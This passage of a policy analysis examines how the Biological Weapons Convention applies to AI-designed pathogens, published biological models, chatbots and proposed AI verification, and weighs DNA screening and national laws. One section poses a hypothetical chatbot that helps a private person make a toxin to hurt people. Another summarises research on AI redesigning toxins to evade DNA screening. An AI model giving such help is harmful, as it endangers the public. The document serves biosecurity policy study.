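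Article III is clearer about deliberate help. It forbids members "in any way to assist" another state to make biological weapons, which by any ordinary meaning covers emailing a design to a foreign weapons programme. Publishing a design is harder to classify. A journal article is available to weapons makers, but it is also the kind of scientific information that members are meant to share under Article X. Under the general law on state responsibility, a government is responsible for helping another state break the law only if it knew the circumstances. That would usually protect ordinary publication, although Article III itself does not mention knowledge.

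Many governments already use export controls to restrict the movement of some scientific information. In 2012, for example, the Dutch authorities required a licence for the bird flu manuscript. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that the growth of biotechnology has increased the volume of transfers subject to export controls, especially of software and technology. Resolution 1540 requires such controls for "related materials", which it defines to include technology that could be used to design weapons.

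Domestic laws are further behind. Alexanian and colleagues found that every state they knew to have companies making DNA to order controlled its export, but domestic lists often name only whole pathogens. The exceptions include Denmark and Hungary, which also apply their export lists at home, and the United States, which regulates DNA that can produce certain viruses or toxins. Article IV requires states to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons. If many governments have not yet applied that duty to physical DNA, they are unlikely to accept soon that it covers sequence data.

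### A model that can produce such designs

A trained model is also a file, containing the numbers the software learned from its data. It can generate many designs but does not describe any particular virus. Most of the designs are useful for peaceful work or have no use.

The second paragraph of Article I bans equipment only if it is "designed to use such agents or toxins" for hostile purposes. On the ordinary meaning of those words, the ban covers a sprayer built to scatter anthrax, but not a fermenter that grows an agent or an AI model that helps to invent one. Even if "equipment" included every tool that contributes to a weapon, the ban would apply only to tools designed for hostile purposes, and nearly all biological models come from people trying to make medicines, enzymes or better crops.

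A government could still break the treaty by training a model specifically to invent weapons. The breach would again be the development of agents, though the link is weaker than with a finished design, because the model might not produce a design and the design might not work. INSS argues that treaties against weapons fall short when the weapon is a "workflow of data and design tools" instead of a single object, which fairly describes the practical problem. The legal problem is smaller than this suggests, because a state that assembles such a workflow to make a weapon is developing the weapon, even if no single part of the workflow is illegal on its own.

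Article I does not ban an AI model intended for peaceful purposes, however dangerous its designs could be. This will alarm some people when anyone can copy the model, but a ban based on capability would also cover much ordinary medical research.

When a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download, Article III does not bind the company, and its government has not transferred anything. The ban on transfers "directly or indirectly" applies to agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, so it probably doesn't extend to a general model. The ban on assistance is broader, and would apply if a government gave the model to a state that it knew was making biological weapons. But if a public laboratory released a model to everyone for medical research, it would be hard to describe the release as assistance to a particular weapons programme.

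Article IV also has a geographical limit, since it requires each member to prevent weapons work only on its own territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. When someone downloads a model in one country and misuses it in another, the second country plainly has a duty to stop the weapons work, but the text is much less clear about whether the first had a duty to prevent the model's release. One government could decide that restricting release is a "necessary" measure, while another could cite Article X and decide that it isn't.

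The rules that now affect releases of AI models come mostly from outside the treaty. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the European Union requires companies to evaluate and test general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but partly exempts models released openly. A model is hard to withdraw once thousands of people have copied it, so the decision to release it determines whether later safeguards can be enforced.

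### A chatbot that helps a private person

In the last case, which involves no government programme, a private person asks a chatbot for help making a toxin to hurt people, and the chatbot helps.

The Convention binds governments, not the user or the company that runs the chatbot. Article IV obliges the user's government to prohibit and prevent the making of the toxin, and most governments would do this through criminal law. If police caught the user with the toxin, the legal position would be simple in any country with such a law.

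The chatbot's advice is a harder case because the literal text of Article III would not clearly cover it, even if a government ran the chatbot. The article's ban on transfers covers "any recipient whatsoever", including individuals, but advice is not among the items it lists. Its ban on assistance mentions only help to "any State, group of States or international organizations", which leaves out private individuals.

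Resolution 1540 fills much of this gap by requiring governments to prohibit private persons from helping to make biological weapons or acting as accomplices. But criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know what the other person intends, so a company whose software answered one of millions of questions would have a strong defence. Prosecutors might have a stronger case against a company that had ignored repeated warnings.

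Whether Article IV obliges governments to require safeguards on chatbots depends on the words "any necessary measures". Alexanian and colleagues argue that governments must control synthetic DNA and should do so by having sellers check orders and customers. Members have agreed that national measures should include "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures", which gives this argument some support. Someone could extend the argument to AI companies, since they too provide something a weapons maker might need.

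The case for requiring safeguards under Article IV is weaker for chatbots than for DNA sales. DNA can be a physical ingredient of a weapon, and a seller can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences. Much of the information a chatbot provides is already in textbooks, and governments that protect free speech would be wary of treating an explanation as a controlled good. Still, a model that corrects a beginner's mistakes offers more help than a textbook. If chatbots start making a large difference to what untrained people can do, governments will find it harder to argue that safeguards are unnecessary, and Article IV could come to require more without any change to its text.

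The company that runs a chatbot, its servers and the user may be in three different countries. Each government has duties within its own jurisdiction, but the Convention does not specify which of them should regulate the chatbot.

### "Future-proof" or outpaced

Two papers that NTI published in 2025 reach opposite conclusions about the treaty's definition, but they disagree less than this suggests because they mostly address different concerns. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, calls the definition "future-proof". Borkar and colleagues, who wrote their paper for an NTI-sponsored competition, think emerging technologies are outpacing it.

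Bijl and colleagues argue that AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and chatbots that make weapons easier to develop all involve biological agents, so the treaty applies if someone uses those agents with hostile intent. This reasoning establishes that the treaty covers an organism designed as a weapon, and explains why the same organism is legal as medicine. It is less helpful for an unbuilt design or a trained model, because no agent exists yet. If someone makes a toxin with a chatbot's advice, the argument covers the toxin but not the advice.

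The definition is not quite as settled as "future-proof" implies. Bijl and colleagues themselves report that after Cuba's complaint about crop pests, Denmark and the Netherlands said the Convention did not cover insects. If members could disagree about whether an insect is a biological agent, they could also disagree about whether a digital file is one.

Bijl and colleagues see the difficulty of proving intent as the treaty's main weakness. They propose scoring laboratories and factories from 1 to 4 on technical risk, management, negligence and openness, and averaging the scores. A facility averaging 4 could face an investigation. The aim is to infer risk from missing safeguards without having to prove hostile intent.

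This framework might help with a laboratory that claims to be making medicine, but averaging the scores could mislead. A well-managed secret programme might score 1 on three of the indicators and 4 on openness, for a fairly reassuring average of 1.75. Because it assesses facilities, the framework is also of little use when the concern is a file, a published model or a conversation with a chatbot.

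Borkar and colleagues identify two gaps, one of which is microbes that attack materials such as steel or concrete. They would cover these by adding "inanimate entities" to the definition of a biological agent. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) also includes threats to materiel among those that members should address. On the better reading, Article I already covers such microbes. AI might make them easier to design, but it did not create the doubt about whether Article I covers them.

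The other gap concerns attacks on computers. Borkar and colleagues describe a hacker who breaks into a DNA company and alters a harmless order so that its machines make DNA for a toxin. They accept that the product is a biological weapon and that the hacking is a new "method of production", which is a good argument that the Convention already covers it. They also want to cover cyberattacks that deprive people of medicines, and cite the 2017 NotPetya attack, which disrupted vaccine production at the drug company Merck and caused more than $1.3 billion in damage. Such attacks are outside Article I because they don't use a biological agent. It's hard to see why Article I should cover them, since a bomb that destroys a vaccine factory also deprives people of vaccines and isn't considered a biological weapon.

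The proposed wording would change some of the harder cases. It adds "digital systems" and "computer code" to the banned equipment, and covers items designed to enable the production of agents as well as their use. A government could no longer keep the design files from an old weapons programme by arguing that they were neither agents nor equipment. A model trained specifically to invent weapons would also be plainly illegal. But the ban would still apply only to code designed for hostile purposes, so open models built for medicine and general chatbots, the systems that worry people most, would remain legal.

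Borkar and colleagues want a review conference or a special meeting to adopt the new wording as an agreed understanding, which would need consensus. The wording would also name particular technologies, which members stopped doing in 2006. A government that disliked the change could object that it rewrites Article I instead of interpreting it, because the text bans equipment designed to *use* agents and the new wording would ban equipment designed to help make them. A separate treaty looks no easier. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

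Borkar and colleagues also argue that AI could make biological weapons more attractive. One reason not to use them has long been that a disease might spread back to the attacker, and more precise design could reduce that danger. This would be a serious change, but it would affect the weapons' appeal, not whether the treaty bans them. The three depositary governments seem to have confused appeal with legal coverage in 1980.

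Other writers who say the treaty has fallen behind often mean something other than its ban. In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), the security scholar Mely Caballero-Anthony writes that its provisions "do not comprehensively address" synthetic biology or research that could be misused. That is true of rules for laboratories, but the treaty still bans a synthetic organism made as a weapon.

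### How much of this is a problem of scope

AI-enabled biology rarely raises real doubt about what Article I bans. The article bans a virus designed as a weapon, even if the same virus would be permitted as medicine. The word "develop" probably covers a government ordering a weapon design or training a model to invent one.

Two narrow doubts remain about the ban itself: whether a government may keep weapon designs after it has stopped its programme, and when work done entirely on a computer starts to count as development. Both could have arisen with paper blueprints, but they matter more when a file is the main thing someone needs to keep.

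Members could address computer designs in a sentence. They could agree, for example, that developing an agent includes designing one on a computer for hostile purposes, and that nobody may keep such a design without a peaceful justification. This would add to the existing position that the ban covers all relevant science, which nobody disputes for a finished virus. It would also be a good use of the method that the adaptation view defends, because it would settle a doubt before anyone exploits it. One risk is that if members debated the sentence and failed to agree, a government with old design files might cite the failure as evidence that the ban doesn't cover them. Iran's proposed amendment in 1996 carried the same kind of risk.

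The sentence would not deal with published models or chatbots, and Article I does not prohibit most of them because their purpose is peaceful. For these systems, the main legal question is what Articles III and IV require of governments when something lawful could help a weapons maker, and the answer depends on what each government considers necessary. Alexanian and colleagues suggest that members formally recognise checks on DNA orders as consistent with their obligations. This would at least point governments towards a particular measure, and members could in principle make a similar statement about safeguards on AI models.

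Officials already seem to treat AI mainly as a practical problem. In February 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the Convention's support unit briefed member states on how advanced AI could affect the way the treaty works. The organisers invited speakers from the European Union's AI office and from research groups, and asked for "implementation-oriented pathways" (UNIDIR, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, 2026). The emphasis was similar in February 2024, when scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste to rehearse a science advisory meeting on the benefits and risks of AI (InterAcademy Partnership, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024).

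## What relying on the Convention for AI-enabled biology would mean

A government that relies on the Convention to deal with AI-enabled biology needs more from it than a ban. Someone has to notice when AI makes something new possible, judge whether it matters for weapons, find out when a state breaks the ban, and help a country under attack. Private developers also have to take precautions, although the Convention doesn't bind them.

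*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard plan for protecting the United States (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides the work in a similar way, with separate chapters on prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. The table compares what the Convention offers for each task with what the Working Group's draft would add if members adopt it in 2027.

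| Task | The Convention today | The draft reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a new capability | Papers from a few governments before each review conference, and briefings by volunteers | Yearly reports from a science mechanism |
| Judge its importance | Debate among diplomats, with no standing scientific body | A committee of up to 25 experts, and temporary groups on narrower subjects |
| Detect a breach | Consultations, complaints to the Security Council, and yearly returns that nobody checks | A working group to discuss verification, but no inspections |
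| Respond to an attack | Help from other members under Article VII, and a database of offers | Recommendations on preparing for and giving such help |
| Reach private developers | Each government's duty to enforce the ban at home | Recommendations on national laws and perhaps a mention of voluntary guidelines for scientists |

Under Article VII, members have to help a country only if it asks and the Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger. A permanent member could veto that decision. Other governments could still send vaccines and doctors voluntarily, and many probably would.

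### A rehearsal of science review

Scientists have already tried out the kind of science mechanism that members are negotiating, with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, ran the trial in two stages to mirror the planned large forum and small committee. Participants in an online meeting in November 2023 acted as the forum and narrowed down the questions. In February 2024 a smaller group met for two days in Trieste, Italy. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers.

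The Trieste group heard three briefings and then split in two. Each half discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security.

Participants identified protein design as the use of AI with immediate relevance to the Convention, and thought a temporary group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists could usefully study it. They noted that AI produces digital designs, so a weapons maker still needs a laboratory, equipment and skilled staff. They knew of no reported attempt to make a biological weapon with AI, and warned that worrying about AI could distract governments from older threats that may be easier to use. Their suggestions included a primer on AI for member states and a standing agenda item on the subject.

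This advice is sensible but mostly general. The trial suggests that scientists from very different countries can agree on a useful text in two days, but it did not include the conditions most likely to cause trouble. The organisers chose the participants, the meetings were private, and the report made no recommendations. Governments would nominate the members of a real committee, and some of those governments might object to what it wrote about their laboratories or companies.

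The report also became outdated quickly. It listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses, though the participants said some of AI's limits might ease with time. Nineteen months later, the Californian researchers announced their AI-designed viruses. A committee reporting every year could have corrected the point in early 2026, while one reporting every five years would have left it uncorrected until 2029.

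Review conferences are even slower. The last one opened on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one meets in 2027. Almost the whole history of widely used chatbots up to then will fall between the two conferences.

Even yearly reports would lag behind individual models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, a new version in August and another in November. A committee that began writing about the first in May would have had an outdated example by the annual meeting in December. The lag would matter less if the committee tracked what AI tools can do instead of particular products. It could ask each year whether they can design viruses that infect human cells, and whether untrained people succeed at laboratory work more often when they use chatbots.

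Acting on a report is harder than writing it. Suppose the mechanism had existed when the researchers announced their viruses in September 2025. With the usual sixty days' notice, a temporary group could have met in November and given members a short assessment in December. But Russia blocked the agenda of that December's annual meeting, which ended after one day, so members would have had no means of acting on the assessment together.

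The draft would therefore help the Convention's member states notice new capabilities much more than it would help them respond together. Yearly reports could still help individual governments, which can change their own laws without other states' agreement.

### An allegation from start to finish

Suppose a member state suspects that its neighbour is building a respiratory virus designed with AI. A defector has brought out a design file, and the neighbour's defence ministry has bought equipment for drying microbes. The neighbour says it is developing a vaccine.

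Under Article V, the accuser can raise the matter privately. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can call a formal meeting of all members, which must take place within 60 days. The accuser can present the file and ask questions there. The neighbour can call the file a forgery, which is more plausible than it used to be. The Trieste participants warned that people could use AI to produce research papers with false data. Even a genuine file would not prove that anyone had built the virus or show what it was for.

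The meeting has no inspectors to send. Its members also decide by consensus, and the neighbour is one of them, so they cannot find that the neighbour has broken the treaty unless it agrees.

In 2022 Russia used this procedure to allege that American-supported work at laboratories in Ukraine had a military purpose. The United States had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over about two decades, and said the work was meant to make them safer and better at detecting disease. Russia requested a formal meeting at the end of June, and 89 member states took part in it in Geneva, with the main discussions held from 5 to 9 September. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions in detail, and many delegations dismissed the charges. The final report recorded that members had reached no consensus on the outcome.

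The next step is a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. The accuser must include all the evidence it can supply. If the Council orders an investigation, every party to the Convention must cooperate. Russia became the first state to use this article in October 2022.

Russia proposed a commission of the Council's fifteen members, including Russia and the United States, and wanted a report by the end of November. UN officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate the claims. When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China supported the proposal, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

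Most governments that spoke found Russia's evidence unconvincing, and only two members voted in favour, so this outcome does not show that the Council would reject a well-supported complaint. However, the Council had no independent body that could examine the evidence before the vote, so each government had to rely on its own intelligence and its view of the two sides. The veto would also protect a permanent member even if it were guilty.

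In the invented case, the complaint will probably fail, whatever the evidence, if one of the Security Council's five permanent members is an ally of the neighbour. If none is, the accuser might find the nine votes it needs, and the Council could send investigators.

The Secretary-General's investigation mechanism avoids the veto. Any UN member state can report an alleged chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team drawn from experts and laboratories nominated by governments. The mechanism can work quickly. In 2013, UN investigators who were already in Syria because of earlier allegations confirmed the use of sarin near Damascus less than four weeks after the attack.

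But the mechanism covers only alleged *use*, as SIPRI notes, and the neighbour is accused only of building a virus, so the Secretary-General could not act until there was a suspected attack. The victim would probably let investigators in, and laboratories could read the virus's genome within days. A genome unlike anything known in nature would be a strong reason to suspect design, but it might not reveal who had designed the virus. If the virus leaked inside the neighbour's own territory, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk, the government could call the outbreak natural and refuse to admit the team. The UN has never used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack.

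An accused government can also invite foreign experts to visit. In November 2018 Georgia admitted experts from other countries to a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work, and they reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The visit reassured governments that were open to persuasion, but Russia kept making accusations. A state that was hiding weapons work could refuse such a visit or take the experts to a different building.

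The draft reforms would change little in this story. The new science committee could help governments judge the accusation by explaining whether a virus like the one in the file was likely to work. But nobody could compel the neighbour to open its laboratory, whereas under the protocol abandoned in 2001 a majority of voting council members could have sent a team. However, Arms Control Today (2024) counts Russia's charges among the events that brought members back to discussing verification.

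### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001.

The announcement took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), on Zanders's blog The Trench, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The United States submitted no paper on the proposal to the Working Group's session that December. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was Iran's, according to CBW Events.

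The fullest public explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, investigate who was responsible and screen orders for DNA. Only the last paragraph of his speech dealt with verification, and it did not mention AI. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped a question about how to make AI reliable enough for verification.

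Zanders could remember only three earlier occasions in 29 years when such a senior American official had addressed BWC delegates, so the visit is some evidence of real interest. But most of DiNanno's suggestions would help governments carry out the treaty or prepare for an attack, not establish whether another state was cheating.

The proposal quickly gained support, perhaps because it committed its supporters to nothing. SIPRI reports that, at the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States invited other countries to join. Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons* quotes the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, welcoming the plan as a step towards transparency. But Russia later blocked the annual meeting's agenda on the same day as the American event, which casts doubt on its support. NTI also welcomed the proposal and was planning its own pilot project.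 Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw an opportunity to strengthen the treaty.

Smith and colleagues write in their March 2026 analysis for SIPRI that such a system could search scientific papers, satellite images and governments' returns for patterns that deserve a closer look. If a country's return listed four high-security laboratories one year and three the next, while its scientists were still publishing from the fourth, software could flag the discrepancy for a person to check.

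It could not determine whether the fourth laboratory was making weapons. Public data on biology are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful and banned work often look the same. The Trieste scientists had similarly concluded that such monitoring would probably not reveal intent. A government could also keep secret work out of the data.

Another difficulty is that even a very good AI system could flag mostly innocent facilities. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the world's 20,000 relevant facilities hide weapons work, and that the system flags nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would produce about 200 false alarms, and only about one flagged facility in 23 would be hiding weapons work. The list would still help inspectors, because it would reduce 20,000 possible visits to about 209. Without inspectors, however, some 200 innocent institutes would be under suspicion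 with no way of clearing them.

The Convention has no inspectors, and Smith and colleagues point out that it also lacks a body where states could challenge an AI system's findings. Members have not agreed on which data to use or how to test the software. If an American system implicated a rival of the United States, the rival would certainly reject the result, and AI could deepen the disagreements it was supposed to settle. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* is slightly more hopeful. It acknowledges that AI cannot create verification that members have not agreed to, but suggests that better handling of information could build trust among them.

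The strongest case for AI is in routine paperwork. Of the 189 member states in mid-2025, only 60 had sent in a return every year since 2020, 76 had sent one in some years, and 53 had sent none. Smith and colleagues attribute most of the missing returns to a lack of staff and poor record-keeping, not to political resistance. An AI system that gathered information from several ministries and drafted the form could therefore help, provided an official checked the draft. Smith and colleagues also consider shared digital ledgers, which could show that nobody had altered a return after submission, but not that the return was accurate.

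### What the adaptation view advises

The ban already covers AI-designed weapons in nearly every case, so the obvious course is to enforce it properly. On the adaptation view, each government should fulfil its Article IV duty by requiring AI developers to test their models for dangerous biological abilities, requiring DNA sellers to check orders, and supervising risky laboratories. Governments can do all of this without a new treaty or Russia's consent.

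This advice suits AI surprisingly well. Companies in the United States and China make most of the strongest general models, so laws in a few countries could reach most of their developers. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also stresses national implementation, and warns that new mechanisms will matter only if governments have the resources, expertise and political support to use them. Smith and colleagues suggest that members spread the work more widely by treating digital tools and training as part of the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X, which might also appeal to developing countries.

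The objection to relying on national laws is that governments must be able and willing to enforce them. Fifty-three members did not submit a single return in more than five years, so many of them are unlikely to be able to supervise an AI laboratory. People in a country with no such laws can also copy a model published in a country with good ones.

More seriously, a government's own laws do little to restrain its secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union could have passed a strong law on laboratory safety and continued its weapons work at Sverdlovsk. National implementation mainly guards against private misuse, so it would not restrain the invented neighbour.

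### What the substitution view advises

On the substitution view, an official who lists the Convention among a country's protections against AI-designed weapons should have to say which task it performs. Citing Article I answers the legal question of whether such weapons are banned, but a health minister also needs to know who would notice a new virus and investigate its origin. The view therefore favours new mechanisms for these tasks, preferably inside the treaty, but elsewhere if its members won't build them there.

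Screening DNA orders is the simplest place to start, because a digital design has to become a physical molecule before it can hurt anyone. The United States issued a screening framework in 2024, but it applied only to buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and a buyer can look for a seller that doesn't screen orders.

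AI also makes the checks harder. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. Software makers fixed much of the problem before the researchers published, but the improved programs still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening is still worth having because it stops careless buyers and can improve as the threat changes, but it would not stop a state that makes its own DNA.

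Laws on AI apply earlier, before a user has a design. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The weakness of such laws is that they often use computing power to decide which models they cover. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Evo 2, one of the models behind the Californian viruses, needed roughly 2 × 10²⁴, about a fifth of the European threshold. Lawmakers could write separate rules for biological models, but these would affect many university groups trying to cure diseases.

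Companies can act much faster than governments. A developer can block a dangerous kind of request within days, and can leave harmful viruses out of a model's training data, as Evo's developers did. But it can also drop a safeguard when a competitor has none. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. A trigger might be a test result that obliges a developer to delay a release. Yearly science reports under the Convention could help governments choose triggers, though members are unlikely to agree on them by consensus.

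In 2020 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan made a more ambitious proposal for an International Agency for Biological Safety, linked to the Convention and accountable to the Security Council. A permanent agency could keep a scientific staff and help countries prepare for outbreaks, which the BWC's support unit is too small to do at scale. But making the agency accountable to the Council would subject it to the same veto that makes Article VI so weak. Governments, which now spend very little on the BWC, would also have to provide much more money and decide how the agency's work would differ from that of the World Health Organization.

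The 1925 Geneva Protocol appeals to delegates who are tired of the BWC's disputes. Supporters could use it to strengthen the Secretary-General's mechanism, for example by training investigators and preparing laboratories to analyse an engineered virus. They could start without agreement from every BWC member. But the Protocol has no secretariat or regular meetings of its own, and a country that relied on a ban on use would be preparing to investigate an attack rather than prevent one.

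The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could also reach a direct understanding. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published the day their leaders met in September 2026, argued that they could begin to fill a gap in leadership on AI and biological weapons. Two governments can reach agreement faster than 190, and these two have authority over most of the leading developers. But they would still need a way to check each other's promises, and other countries would have no say.

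Moving the work elsewhere could also damage the Convention. If the governments with the most money and expertise put their effort into AI laws and small groups of allies, poorer members would have less reason to keep negotiating in Geneva, where they at least have a vote. The BWC is the only treaty that forbids all its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons. Screening rules and company safeguards could make that ban harder to break but could not replace it.
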